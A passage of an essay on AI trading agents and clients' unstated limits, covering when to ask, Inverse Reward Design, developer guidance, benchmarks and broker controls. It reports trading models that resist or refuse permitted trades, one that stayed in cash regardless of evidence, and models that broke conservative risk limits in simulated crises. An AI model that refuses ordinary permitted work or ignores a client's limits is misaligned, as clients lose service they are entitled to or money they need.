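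The expected harm, p × L, is $400, or 20 times the cost of asking. Asking is worth $3,130 on average, trading without asking is worth $2,750, and holding back is worth nothing. In the earlier example of bank records, a trail of savings raised the chance of a planned purchase to 74%, and the absence of one lowered it to about 5%. Asking is the best option for any p between 0.5% and 99.4%, so the agent should ask in both cases.

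Under the same rule, the agent should not ask about small orders. If a client orders $200 of Ford shares and a breach would do $20 of harm, p × L is only $2.

If the agent can't reach the client, trading has the better average outcome on these figures as long as p is below 47%. An agent that considers only averages would therefore risk the house deposits of one client in ten because the other nine stand to gain.

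### Wrong answers, repeated questions and moving markets

Clients don't always answer correctly. Let s be the chance that a client with a limit reveals it when asked, and f the chance that a client without one reports a limit by mistake. Asking then beats trading when:

p × s × L > c + (1 − p) × f × B

If s is 70% and f is zero, the left side is $280 and the right side is $20, so the agent should still ask. But if f is 10%, the right side rises to $335, and the agent should trade without asking. False alarms are expensive because nine in ten clients have no limit, and each false alarm leaves $60,000 in cash. A vague question such as "Are you worried about losing money?" will cause many false alarms, while a specific one such as "Will you need any of this money in the next two years?" should cause few.

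With s at 70% and no false alarms, a "no" lowers the chance of a limit from 10% to about 3%. Asking again would still be worth about $90 if the second answer were independent of the first, but it rarely is, because a client who doesn't connect the deposit with investing will probably leave it out twice. A different question, such as one about large purchases, is more useful than repeating the first.

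One good answer can also cover many trades. If an agent makes 40 trades in a morning, asking before each one uses up $800 of the client's time and patience, while asking once about dates and amounts uses $20. Frequent questions also lower s, since people start tapping "yes" without reading. In this example, a question isn't worth asking once s falls below 5%.

Waiting for a reply usually costs less than it seems to. The expected gain on $60,000 is about $8 a day, so trading without an answer would become the better choice only after about seven weeks. But at 20% volatility, an all-equity account of that size typically moves by about $1,700 in a week, and a client who misses a rise that large may blame the agent, though they are less likely to thank it when they miss a fall.

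Some opportunities to trade are gone before the client wakes up. Asking then has the same result as holding back, but costs $20. With p and L as before, the agent should trade only if B is more than $444. The agent would do better to ask the client on the first day what to do when they can't be reached.

An account that is already in equities stays exposed to the market when the agent holds back. If the agent finds signs that the client is buying a house but can't ask because the client is on a long flight, doing nothing leaves the deposit at risk. Betterment's clients were exposed in the same way while the company paused trading.

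Answering an agent's question costs an institution more than it costs an individual. A foundation's investment committee might meet four times a year, and preparing a paper for it could take $5,000 of staff time. But if there is a 2% chance that the foundation has an unstated limit the trade would breach, and a breach would cost $2 million, the expected loss from trading without asking is $40,000, eight times the cost of the paper. A mandate can reduce the cost of asking by naming someone who may answer between meetings.

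### Treating an instruction as evidence

An agent should not set p to zero just because "grow this" mentions no limit. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) explains why. It treats the reward a designer writes for a robot as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as a definition of it. The evidence covers only the situations the designer had in mind.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer tests the reward on maps of dirt and grass without thinking of lava. When the robot later meets lava, it may drive straight through if it follows the reward literally. But a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the designer's maps. The designer's choice of reward is therefore no evidence of what they want the robot to do about lava, and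 the robot should be unsure.

In the method's mathematics, the probability that a designer writes a particular reward is proportional to

e^(β × V)

V is the average score, judged by the designer's true wishes, of a robot that follows the written reward in the environment the designer had in mind. The constant β reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible set of true wishes. An exact calculation would require solving a planning problem for every reward the designer could have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations. One of them treats the written reward as β demonstrations of good behaviour by the designer and applies inverse reinforcement learning.

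"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on simulated grids. The designer's maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the easier version, the robot could identify lava directly. In a harder one, it saw only 50 numbers for each square, and the designer had no category for lava. In both versions, robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the designer's reward literally. All the methods did much worse when a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets first labelled each square. For literal robots, this was because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for a target. For inverse reward design, it was because the method had to use behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which made the reward and its uncertainty harder to infer.

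In the house buyer's case, the instruction "grow this" corresponds to the written reward, and a market crash corresponds to the lava. Most people who type those words are probably picturing ordinary years. If equities rise by 8%, an all-equity account suits clients whether or not they have a deposit to pay, so both kinds of client might give the same instruction. The instruction therefore leaves p at 10%. "Grow this until I retire in 2055" would lower p, because few people with a payment due next year would write that.

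A manager can read an institutional mandate in the same way. If it bans tobacco but doesn't mention perpetual futures, the manager might conclude that these futures are allowed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to everyday inferences like this, in which "some of the apples are red" suggests that others are not. The manager's inference is reasonable for products the drafters knew about. But if the trustees signed the mandate before these futures were available to them, the omission isn't evidence that they are allowed.

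The method works only if the client's true wishes are among the possibilities the agent considers. If the developer never thought of religious objections to earning interest, the agent can't infer that a client has one. The method also assumes that designers make random errors, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that real errors may be systematic. Clients' omissions probably are systematic, since many people leave out the same things for the same reasons.

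### Planning without an answer

If the client doesn't reply, the agent must choose a portfolio that allows for several readings of the instruction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the average reward across the readings ignores the uncertainty, because it produces the same plan as a single averaged reward. Their robot instead picks the route whose lowest reward across the plausible readings is highest. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists related approaches, such as avoiding actions whose reward varies widely between readings.

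A chance constraint is less strict, because it only caps the probability of breaking a limit. The table shows the results of applying both approaches to the $60,000, using the same return assumptions as before.

| Planning rule | Share in equities | Average gain over cash | Left after a 34% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average result | 100% | $3,500 | $39,600 |
| At most a 1% chance of losing the deposit, across all clients | 100% | $3,500 | $39,600 |
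| At most a 1% chance of losing it, for a client who has one | 56% | $1,960 | $48,576 |
| Worst case, if the client may need $45,000 | 25% | $875 | $54,900 |
| Worst case, if the client may need all $60,000 | 0% | $0 | $60,000 |

The chance constraint gives no protection when it applies to all clients together. Only one in ten has a deposit and only 8% of those would lose it, so the overall chance is 0.8% even with everything in equities. The constraint should apply only to the clients who have a deposit. Even then, a 50% fall would leave $43,200, which is $1,800 less than the $45,000 needed.

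Worst-case planning protects the deposit in any crash, but it ignores how likely each reading of the client's needs is. If the agent considers the remote possibility that the client needs all $60,000, it holds no shares. If it also considers that the client may be relying on growth to retire, cash is no longer safe either. The result depends heavily on which readings the developer chose to include.

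How an agent holds back also depends on what it compares each plan with. One version of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' method compares plans with the robot's starting position, so a very uncertain robot stays where it is. A very uncertain trading agent would likewise leave a new account in cash, but if a client had inherited $60,000 of a single company's shares, it would keep them all, which is risky. Comparing plans with typical behaviour in the designer's environment worked best in their tests, though they expect the best choice to vary.

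The agent can also favor trades that it can undo. It can sell an index fund within a day, but not a deposit locked for two years, and it may be unable to sell a thinly traded token at anything near the quoted price. Some sales are also hard to undo. Selling shares with a $20,000 gain could cost $3,000 in tax, at a rate of 15%, and buying them back doesn't recover the tax. Selling an investment doesn't recover the losses since the agent bought it, so an all-equity portfolio isn't safe just because it is easy to sell.

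For the house buyer, a sensible plan is for the agent to put $15,000 in an index fund, leave $45,000 in cash and ask when the client will need the money. Keeping the $45,000 out of the market for a week costs about $43 in expected return. If the client has no plans for it, the agent can invest it too.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be essential to solving the problem. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) added them, using software that prompts the designer to compare possible rewards and selects the comparisons expected to be most informative.

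### What Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to do

Agents built on language models also inherit their developers' general guidance about unstated wishes. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Under this guidance, Claude should read a request "neither too literally nor too liberally" and consider the user's final goals and background desiderata, which are implicit standards that a user might not mention even if asked about their goals. For instance, a programmer probably doesn't want Claude to switch to another programming language.

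Keeping the house deposit safe seems to be a standard of this kind, but unlike the programming language, which is visible in the user's files, the deposit may not be visible anywhere. Askell and colleagues want Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation, ask when there is "genuine ambiguity", and avoid making too many assumptions about what the user "really" wants. If only one client in ten has a deposit, the most plausible interpretation is that this client doesn't. A model that acted on that interpretation without asking would buy equities, even though p × L is 20 times the cost of asking. The likelihood of a reading therefore matters less than the consequences of wrongly rejecting it.

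Under the constitution, Claude should also give weight to instructions from operators, the companies that build products on it. Claude should generally follow a restrictive instruction that plausibly has a legitimate business reason, but give less benefit of the doubt the more harm the instruction could do. A broker might tell its agent not to discuss customers' personal finances, to avoid giving regulated advice. That could be a legitimate reason, but the instruction would also stop the agent from asking the question that protects the deposit.

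Under the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's equivalent document, the assistant should identify the steps that depend on its guesses about what the user wants, and check those guesses with the user where that makes sense (OpenAI, 2025). This is closer to the p × L rule, because it starts from what a wrong assumption would change. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

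OpenAI published a revised Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, also from OpenAI, explains that models need to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what the user wants. Under the new version, models should also follow relevant professional norms. For an agent that manages a client's money, one such norm is surely to find out when the client will need it.

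In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar in practice to the old one. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The instruction "Grow this" is a difficult case because the client's wish for growth and the agent's duty of care call for different portfolios. Both companies' documents describe how they intend their models to behave, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as intended.

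### Do agents ask?

Experiments from 2025 and 2026, mostly outside finance, suggest that models benefit from asking but often don't recognise when they should.

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on travel planning with simulated users who began with vague goals and revealed their preferences gradually, often indirectly. On average, the models' answers matched everything the user wanted only 20% of the time. Even the best models uncovered fewer than 30% of users' preferences by asking. Missing a hotel preference does little harm, but a trading agent that missed 70% of its clients' limits would be dangerous.

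In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed details from software bug reports and let coding agents question a simulated user who had the full report. Asking improved the agents' performance on the incomplete reports by up to 74%. But the agents had trouble telling incomplete reports from complete ones, so they didn't reliably ask when it would have helped.

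Knowing what to ask is a separate skill from solving the problem. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gave models problems that lacked one necessary fact and had them choose the right question from a list. The models did well on school mathematics but were right only 40% to 50% of the time on logic and planning problems, including some they could solve when given all the facts. An agent could likewise be excellent at building portfolios and still fail to recognise that it needs a date from the client.

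*Implicit Intelligence* (2026) tested whether agents could discover unstated constraints in 205 scenarios. Each request looked simple, but the agent could find a hidden constraint by exploring its surroundings. The best of 16 models passed 48.3% of them. A trading agent faces much the same problem when it has access to bank records but isn't told to look at them.

Newer, more capable models may well do better. The financial evidence is also somewhat more encouraging, since GPT-5.2 usually brought up emergency savings with clients who hadn't mentioned them. But a model can score well on any of these tests by asking more questions, so researchers should also count the unnecessary ones.

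### The costs of caution

A cautious agent can fail its clients too. Askell and colleagues write that an unhelpful response is never "trivially 'safe'", and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot avoids anything unfamiliar, which would include a giant pot of gold as well as lava. If inflation is 3% and an account earns no interest, $60,000 loses about $2,000 of its purchasing power in 14 months and almost 60% in 30 years. Interest may make up for this, but the client still misses the higher return on shares. If shares earn 5 percentage points a year more than cash, a client who holds them for 30 years ends up with about four times as much as one who holds cash.

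On Robinhood's earnings call of 29 July 2026, an analyst asked what the company was learning from customers who used agents. Its chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said that many models aren't familiar with being used for trading, so "sometimes they'll fight you" and say they don't really want to trade (Robinhood, 2026). He said the customer then has to work hard to get the model to do what they want. Tenev said Robinhood was trying to remove two sources of friction: this reluctance and the need to connect an outside agent to Robinhood.

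Tenev didn't say which trades the models resisted. A model fails at its job if it refuses to buy $200 of Ford shares for an adult who asked for them, but hesitating to put $60,000 into equities before knowing when the client will need the money is part of an adviser's job. Both behaviors would frustrate a customer in a hurry, and a company that earns more when customers trade has a reason to remove both. Developers should instead train the model to ask one specific question rather than show general reluctance, and to trade promptly once it has the answer.

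Too many questions also defeat the purpose of delegating, and people respond by supervising less. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that new users of its coding agent let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Some of them had probably learned to trust the agent, but others may have been tired of approving things. An agent that saves its questions for decisions with a high p × L is more likely to get a considered answer from the client.

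Overriding a client who has considered a risk and accepted it is paternalism. Paternalism can also increase a client's risk, as when models that had received a warning about unreliable answers moved clients who wanted no financial risk into shares. Askell and colleagues want Claude to voice its concerns but respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Trustees have less freedom to choose their risks because the money belongs to a charity or to pensioners, so an agent has more reason to hold them to the purpose of the mandate.

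An agent managing an individual's money needs to distinguish a limit the client has overlooked from a risk they have chosen. It can tell the client once, in dollars, that a fall like the one in 2020 would leave them with $39,600. If the client replies that they need $45,000 for a house, the agent has found the limit. If they reply that they can afford the loss and still want only equities, the agent should buy them.

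## Enforcing limits outside the model

An agent that has learned about the house deposit still has to account for it in every trade for the next 14 months. Lobstar Wilde lost track of its balance after one reset, and a limit that exists only in a conversation can disappear the same way. The model can also make an exception for a promising trade. Software outside the model avoids both problems by checking each order against stored limits, though someone first has to turn the client's words into numbers.

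### From a phrase to a number

*OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026), released in August, is a working example. It is a test environment in which an agent manages a simulated $1 million portfolio of S&P 500 shares. The user can describe the mandate with one of three words, each of which stands for fixed limits. The last column applies those limits to the house buyer's $60,000, assuming as much of it is in shares as they allow.

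| Mandate | Most in one company | Most companies | Least cash | Left after a 34% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 5% | 30 | 10% | $41,640 |
| Balanced | 10% | 20 | None | $39,600 |
| Aggressive | 25% | 10 | None | $39,600 |

The user can also write a phrase such as "a cautious retiree". A language model then has to fill in a form with the same kinds of limits and score its confidence. If the score is low or the phrase contradicts itself, the software flags the phrase and applies the balanced limits. This happens once, before trading starts.

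From then on, fixed code enforces the numeric limits. A language model proposes how much to hold in each company, and a program called the critic corrects the proposal. The critic keeps only the permitted number of companies, trims any holding above its cap and scales the portfolio down to leave the required cash. If the model proposes 14% in one company under a balanced mandate, the critic cuts it to 10%, regardless of the model's reasoning.

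### Is "balanced" a safe default?

The default isn't safe for the house buyer, because the balanced limits let the agent put everything in shares. Even the conservative limits would leave the account $3,360 short of the deposit after a 34% fall. The three mandates differ mainly in how concentrated the portfolio can be, and all allow at least 90% in shares. In a two-month test in spring 2026, balanced portfolios had average maximum drawdowns of 7.3% to 9.0%, depending on the models used, against 8.6% for a fund that tracks the index. These limits are reasonable for a benchmark that compares stock-picking agents, but a product that copied the default would be dangerous, and Cai and colleagues warn that the benchmark is not a deployable trading system.

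The confidence score also protects clients less than it seems to, because it can reflect how clearly a phrase points to a set of limits but not what the client left out. A model might confidently read "grow this" as an aggressive mandate, and the software would then never flag it. The phrase "a cautious retiree" describes temperament but not when the retiree next needs money.

A better default would be to leave new money in cash and send the client the flag as a question, with the limits stated in dollars: "The agent may put all $60,000 into shares, with up to $6,000 in each company."

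If the client did mention the deposit, the software needs to store the amount, $45,000, and the date. If the form recorded a 75% cash minimum instead, and the $15,000 in shares lost half its value, the account would be worth $52,500. The minimum would then be $39,375, so the agent could spend $5,625 of the deposit on more shares.

### The controls that brokers offer

The most effective control is a separate account that holds only the money the agent may trade. Robinhood restricts outside agents to a dedicated agentic account, so a house buyer who deposits $15,000 there and leaves $45,000 at the bank has limited the possible loss to $15,000, provided the agent can't borrow. Coinbase also offers an isolated portfolio, but customers can let the agent use their main account instead.

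Other controls restrict the trades themselves. Roberts reported that Robinhood's customers can limit how much an in-app agent trades at a time. Coinbase wrote in June that it would soon add maximum trade sizes and spending rules, and by August Finder listed trade-size caps, capital limits and asset permissions among Coinbase's controls.

Some asset restrictions come from the platform and can change. Robinhood's agents could trade only shares in May but can now also trade options and crypto, according to Finder's guide to the service. They still can't place options orders with several parts or transfer crypto. A client who never wanted options should block them explicitly, if the platform allows it, rather than rely on the agent being unable to trade them.

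Approvals let the client stop a trade. Robinhood turns them on by default for in-app agents, according to its *Put institutional power to work*, but Finder's guide reports that the company is still rolling them out for outside agents. Public's customers approve each agent before it starts, which is a much broader permission than approving each trade.

A notification arrives too late to prevent the trade it reports, but a client who reads it can disconnect the agent before the next one. Disconnecting may not stop orders the agent has already sent. Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, pausing the agent doesn't cancel orders that Robinhood has already received.

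A warning that goes only to the agent is even weaker. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists one tool that simulates an order and returns warnings, and another that places the order. If an agent can place an order without simulating it first, the warnings are only advice.

### Checks that protect the broker

Brokers must also run their own checks. In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), their systems must reject orders that would take a customer past a preset credit or capital threshold, and orders that look like errors because of their price, size or apparent duplication. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

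The rule's stated aim is to limit the broker's own financial exposure. FINRA's *Market Access* says the rule also aims to protect other market participants, the integrity of trading and the stability of the financial system, but it does not mention the customer's savings. If the house buyer's agent entered an order for $6 million by mistake, these checks should stop it, because the broker could have to pay for it. An order for $60,000 of shares in an account with $60,000 in cash would normally pass, because it puts only the customer's money at risk.

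Firms can choose bad limits even for required controls. According to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, FINRA's 2026 oversight report found that some firms had set unreasonable capital and credit thresholds.

### Coding an institution's mandate

Institutional managers have checked orders against clients' mandates for decades. Compliance staff read the mandate clause by clause and code the rules a computer can test. Some rules block an order, while others only warn the trader, who can continue after recording a reason. The software also checks the portfolio after trading, because price changes can push a holding over its limit even when nobody trades.

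For the foundation in the first section, the staff could code "at least 70% in equities" in a few minutes. "No tobacco" takes more thought, since they must decide whether it covers a supermarket that sells cigarettes or a fund with 1% in a tobacco company. Unilever's downside tolerance is even harder to code, because no single trade breaches it and someone would first have to choose the missing probability.

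The mandate doesn't mention the grants due in June, so nobody codes them into the software, and enforcing the written rule can then make matters worse. Suppose the foundation has $72 million in shares and $28 million in bonds and cash, and shares fall 30% in the spring. Shares are now 64% of the portfolio, so the software reports a breach. To correct it, the manager would have to buy about $4.5 million of shares just before the foundation needs cash for the grants.

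| Control | Whom it mainly protects | Does it protect the house deposit? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | The client's money outside it | Yes, if the client moves in only $15,000 |
| Trade-size cap | The client, from one large mistake | No |
| Asset permissions | The client, from products they ruled out | No, if the agent can buy shares |
| Approval of each trade | The client, if they understand its effect | Only if they connect the trade with the deposit |
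| Notification | The client, from further trades | No |
| Market Access Rule | The broker and the market | No |
| Coded mandate | The client, and the manager from a lawsuit | Only if someone wrote down a cash minimum |

Approvals help the broker as well, since they support its position that every decision was the customer's.

### What the checks miss

A $5,000 cap on each trade doesn't stop an agent from making 12 such trades and putting the whole $60,000 into shares. The terms for Robinhood's employee testers allowed automated tasks to run as often as every minute, so with approvals off the agent could have made all 12 trades in 12 minutes.

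Cumulative caps slow this down. Circle's *Custom policies* describes limits on how much an agent can move of two digital currencies, one tied to the dollar and the other to the euro. Customers who set these limits must set one each for a single transaction, a day, a week and a month. But even a cap of $5,000 a month on share purchases would let the agent invest everything within a year, two months before the house buyer needs the deposit. Protecting the deposit requires a limit on the total held in shares, or a minimum held in cash.

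A cap on order size can slow an agent that is trying to reduce risk. If a $5,000 cap applies to sales, an agent that has to sell $45,000 of shares in a falling market needs nine orders. Software should therefore treat sales that bring an account back within its limits differently from purchases.

Position limits miss holdings that fall together. If an account holds n companies in equal amounts, each with volatility s, and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the account's volatility is:

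s × √(1 ÷ n + (1 − 1 ÷ n) × ρ)

If an account is split equally among ten companies, each with a volatility of 30%, the account's volatility is 16% if the correlation between them is 0.2, and 27% if it is 0.8. Both portfolios comply with a 10% cap on each holding. A customer who asks for ten suppliers to the AI industry might get the second. A crude cap could also block a much safer choice. If the house buyer put $15,000, which is 25% of the account, in an index fund, software that counts the fund as a single holding would reject the purchase.

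*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI trading systems, describes a measure that accounts for correlation. The measure multiplies each holding's weight by its covariance with the whole portfolio, and these products add up to the portfolio's variance. A limit on these contributions would distinguish the two portfolios above, as long as the estimated correlations were right. But correlations tend to rise in a crash, so estimates from calm markets are usually too low.

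How well a drawdown limit protects an account depends on what the software does when the account reaches it. RustyBT's *Risk management*, the documentation for an open-source trading library, lists four responses to a breach: warn, reduce the position, reject the order or halt trading. Halting trading doesn't sell the shares an account already holds, so the account can keep losing money. If the house buyer's all-equity account stops trading after a 20% fall, it still has $48,000, but it will lose part of the deposit if the market's total fall reaches 34%.

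A check on one account also misses the rest of the household's money. Suppose a client has $200,000 in their employer's shares elsewhere. The software finds none in the agent's account, so it lets the agent buy $6,000 more. If the other holding is also at Robinhood, an outside agent can see it, even though a limit on the agentic account doesn't cover it.

### Controls that few researchers test

Xia and colleagues reviewed 185 studies, of which 80 tested a system's trades on historical data, in a simulation or in a live market. They found that designs often include risk controls, but experiments rarely isolate their effect. Papers mention position limits, drawdown triggers and kill switches but seldom describe them in enough detail to reproduce. Similarly, none of the 11 earlier benchmarks and agents that Cai and colleagues compared enforced a client's written mandate on the portfolio.

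To isolate a control's effect, researchers can run the same agent in the same market with and without it, then compare the losses it prevented with the gains it prevented. OpenPM does part of this by recording the model's proposals before the critic changes them. None of the 90 proposals from five models broke the balanced limits, although 24 had a holding at exactly 10%, so the critic's mandate limits changed nothing in this experiment. A separate limit, based on how easily the agent could trade each share, reduced holdings in 37 of the 90. The models had the mandate in their prompts but couldn't see this trading limit directly.

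This is encouraging evidence that models can follow simple numerical limits. But the experiments used only the balanced mandate, so they don't test how well the software converts a phrase like "a cautious retiree" into numbers. If that conversion is wrong, even a critic that works correctly will enforce the wrong limit. Xia and colleagues recommend checking these conversions against a fixed set of test cases.

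### Combining fixed rules with judgement

Fixed rules are useful because they are predictable. The same order in the same account always gets the same result, an auditor can repeat the check years later, and a misleading news story can't change the outcome. Even a model that broke a limit in only 1% of its daily decisions would do so about three times in 14 months, and one breach could be enough to lose the deposit. OpenPM's 90 compliant proposals, all for the same trading day, can't rule out a failure rate that low.

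Unlike coded rules, a model can detect signs of change that nobody anticipated. A rule for share purchases doesn't cover a payment to a mortgage broker or a message that mentions an accepted offer. A model can recognise that either one makes the old limits doubtful, and check with the client.

Xia and colleagues suggest using fixed code to stop trades quickly and language models to explain afterwards what went wrong. When the limits are a client's own, the model should also propose limits, watch for signs that they are out of date, and tighten them while it waits for the client's answer. Only the client should be able to loosen them. Similarly, the Market Access Rule generally keeps financial controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Circle emails the customer a one-time code to confirm a change of limits, which is a sensible safeguard unless the agent can read the customer's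 email.

If the model can tighten limits, an overcautious one could gradually move every client into cash. Cai and colleagues excluded another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from their results because it held almost nothing but cash regardless of the evidence. Its portfolios would have passed every balanced limit. Clients should therefore see each change immediately and be able to reverse it.

The model would ask the house buyer about the money, and the buyer would confirm the $45,000 and the date. Before each purchase, the code would subtract the new order and any unfilled ones from the cash balance, and reject the purchase if less than $45,000 remained. It would allow the first three $5,000 orders and reject the fourth. If the buyer mentioned in the fifth month that they now needed $49,000, the code would keep enforcing the $45,000 minimum, so the model would have to notice the change.

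## Testing whether limits hold when markets or clients change

An agent can keep every limit in a trial and still break one in its first bad month with a real client. The usual reason is distribution shift, a difference between the agent's test conditions and those in which it acts. For an agent that manages money, the shift can come from the market or the client.

Markets change when prices crash, when buyers disappear and a sale raises far less than the quoted price, or when investments that usually move separately fall together, as shares and bonds did in 2022. A client can also become less able to bear losses while the portfolio stays the same, for example after losing a job, falling ill or learning that a property seller wants to complete in six months instead of 14. Price data won't show an agent these changes in the client's circumstances.

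Markets and a client's circumstances can change at the same time, because a recession can bring both a market fall and a job loss. Suppose the house buyer holds 60% of the $60,000 in equities. A 34% fall in equities leaves $47,760, enough for the $45,000 deposit. If the buyer loses their job and withdraws $6,000 to live on, $54,000 remains, which is also enough. If both happen, the account holds $41,760, which is $3,240 too little. Tests that change only one thing at a time would miss this shortfall.

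### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has managed an account for 36 months without a breach. If the chance of a breach were 8% a month, the agent would still have about a one in 20 chance of a clean record, because 0.92³⁶ is about 0.05. At 95% confidence, the record therefore rules out only breach rates above about 8% a month. At that rate, the house buyer would have a 69% chance of at least one breach in 14 months. To rule out rates above 1% a month, the agent would need 299 clean months, or almost 25 years.

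Even this assumes that every month carries the same risk, and a shift in markets or clients changes that risk. Adding more accounts provides only limited evidence about market changes, because all the accounts are exposed to the same market. Robinhood's 150,000 customers with agent accounts produce 150,000 account-months of data every month, but if the market was calm, all of that data comes from the same calm month. The data is much better evidence about changes in clients, since some of those customers will have lost a job or bought a house.

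Once breaches do occur, a tester can check whether there are too many. The standard method for value at risk (VaR) is a test that the economist Paul Kupiec published in 1995. Suppose an agent keeps 60% of the house buyer's account in equities and reports a one-day VaR of $1,050 at 99%. Losses should exceed $1,050 on one day in 100, or on 2.5 days in a year of 250 trading days. If T is the number of days, x the number of breaches and p the promised rate, the test statistic is:

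LR = 2 × [x × ln(x ÷ (T × p)) + (T − x) × ln((T − x) ÷ (T × (1 − p)))]

If the promised rate is right, LR exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. With seven breaches, the two terms in the brackets are 7.21 and −4.46, so LR is 5.5 and the tester should conclude that the agent understates the risk. Six breaches give an LR of 3.6, which passes. Zero breaches give 5.0, which fails. An account that never exceeds its VaR in 250 days is probably taking less risk than the agent reports, which is also a fault if the client asked for growth.

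A year of data gives the test little power. If the true breach rate were 2%, twice what the agent promised, the test would detect it only about 24% of the time. The test also ignores the size and timing of losses, so seven large breaches in two weeks count the same as seven small ones spread over the year. And it can't be used on the deposit, because the buyer needs that money only on one date.

### Ten models in a calm year and three crises

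*PORTBENCH* (Zhao, Chen and Su, 2026) tested whether models that keep a client's limits in a normal market also keep them in a crisis. Ten models, all from Chinese developers, each divided a simulated portfolio among up to 98 assets, including shares, bonds, commodities and crypto, for a conservative, a balanced and an aggressive investor. The models made monthly decisions in the normal period, 2024, and weekly decisions in three stress periods: the Chinese market shock of August 2015 to February 2016, the COVID crash of February to May 2020, and the decline of May to December 2022.

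| | Conservative | Balanced | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawdown limit | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Largest drawdown by any model, 2024 | 9.6% | 14.2% | 16.8% |
| Largest drawdown by any model, stress windows | 17.7% | 22.2% | 19.8% |
| Models over the limit, 2015–16 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Models over the limit, 2020 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Models over the limit, 2022 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

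All 30 combinations of model and profile stayed within their drawdown limits in 2024, but every model broke the conservative limit at least once in the stress windows. The aggressive limit was barely tested, since no aggressive portfolio lost as much as 20%.

A small drawdown in 2024 did not predict a small one in a crisis. Under the balanced profile, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the smallest drawdown of the ten models in 2024, at 6.56%, and the largest in the COVID window, at 22.19%. Qwen3.7-Max went from the second largest to the smallest. The rank correlation between the two periods, calculated from the published figures, is −0.78, so the order of the models largely reversed. The correlation is also negative for the other two profiles, but it is weaker and, with only ten models, could easily be due to chance.

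The conservative profile also capped shares and crypto at 40% of the portfolio and required at least 40% in bonds and cash. Nine of the ten models never met both conditions at once in their 11 decisions in 2024, and the tenth did so only twice. Their drawdowns stayed below 10% because the market didn't fall far that year. A tester who checked holdings as well as losses would have found the problem without waiting for a crash.

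Part of the failure probably comes from the benchmark's design. Each model used three separate prompts to interpret the market, choose which assets to buy or sell, and then set the amounts. The investor's profile appeared only in the first two, so the model had to set the amounts without seeing the limits. Switching from the conservative to the aggressive profile raised the proportion of money in equities and crypto by only 17.5 percentage points on average, although the caps were 50 points apart. The models also tended to spread the money widely, and more than half of the available assets were equities or crypto.

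Agents do better when a rule reaches the step that sets the amounts. In the OpenPM tests, the rule reached that step, and none of the models' proposals broke a mandate limit. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested trading agents in the markets of 2020, 2022 and 2026. One agent, based on GPT-5.6 Luna, reduced the share it held in stocks by 30.3 percentage points when its prompt included a rule to hold 30% in cash if the market looked uncertain or hostile. The share fell in all six paired runs, and the agent's maximum drawdown fell by 9.4 points.

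### Would a simple portfolio have passed?

Zhao and colleagues compared the models with six simple strategies but report those strategies' drawdowns only for 2024. That year, the drawdown was 6.2% for an equal split across all the assets and 6.0% for a mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds. Their results for the stress windows therefore don't show whether the models stayed within limits better or worse than a simple rule would have.

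Rough arithmetic suggests that the simple portfolios would have failed as well. An equal split would have about 44% in shares, so if share prices fell 34%, it would lose 15%, well over the conservative limit. The 60/40 mix would lose about 20%, right at the balanced limit. Even a portfolio that respected the conservative cap of 40% in shares could lose 13.6%. To stay within the 10% drawdown limit, it could hold no more than 29% in shares, assuming that everything else kept its value, but bonds lost value in 2022.

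Zhao and colleagues report Sharpe ratios for every window, and these show how much the type of crisis matters. The models beat the equal split on this measure in 23 of 30 cases in 2020, when the market crashed and recovered quickly, but in none of 30 during the long decline of 2022. Passing a test on one of these crises would be weak evidence that a model would pass on the other.

The house buyer could still have covered the deposit in all 90 stress runs, since a 22.2% drawdown from the opening balance leaves about $46,700. But no model was told about the deposit, and none of the test windows was as bad as 2008. The test was also easier than working for a real client, because someone had written the limits down. A trading agent told only to "grow this" would first have to work out what the limits are.

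### Why past crises make poor tests

The models in PortBench came out in 2026, after all of its historical periods had ended, so their training data may include what happened in those periods. A model trained on data about the March 2020 crash might sell its shares that February and look prudent, but having that data wouldn't help a client in the next crash.

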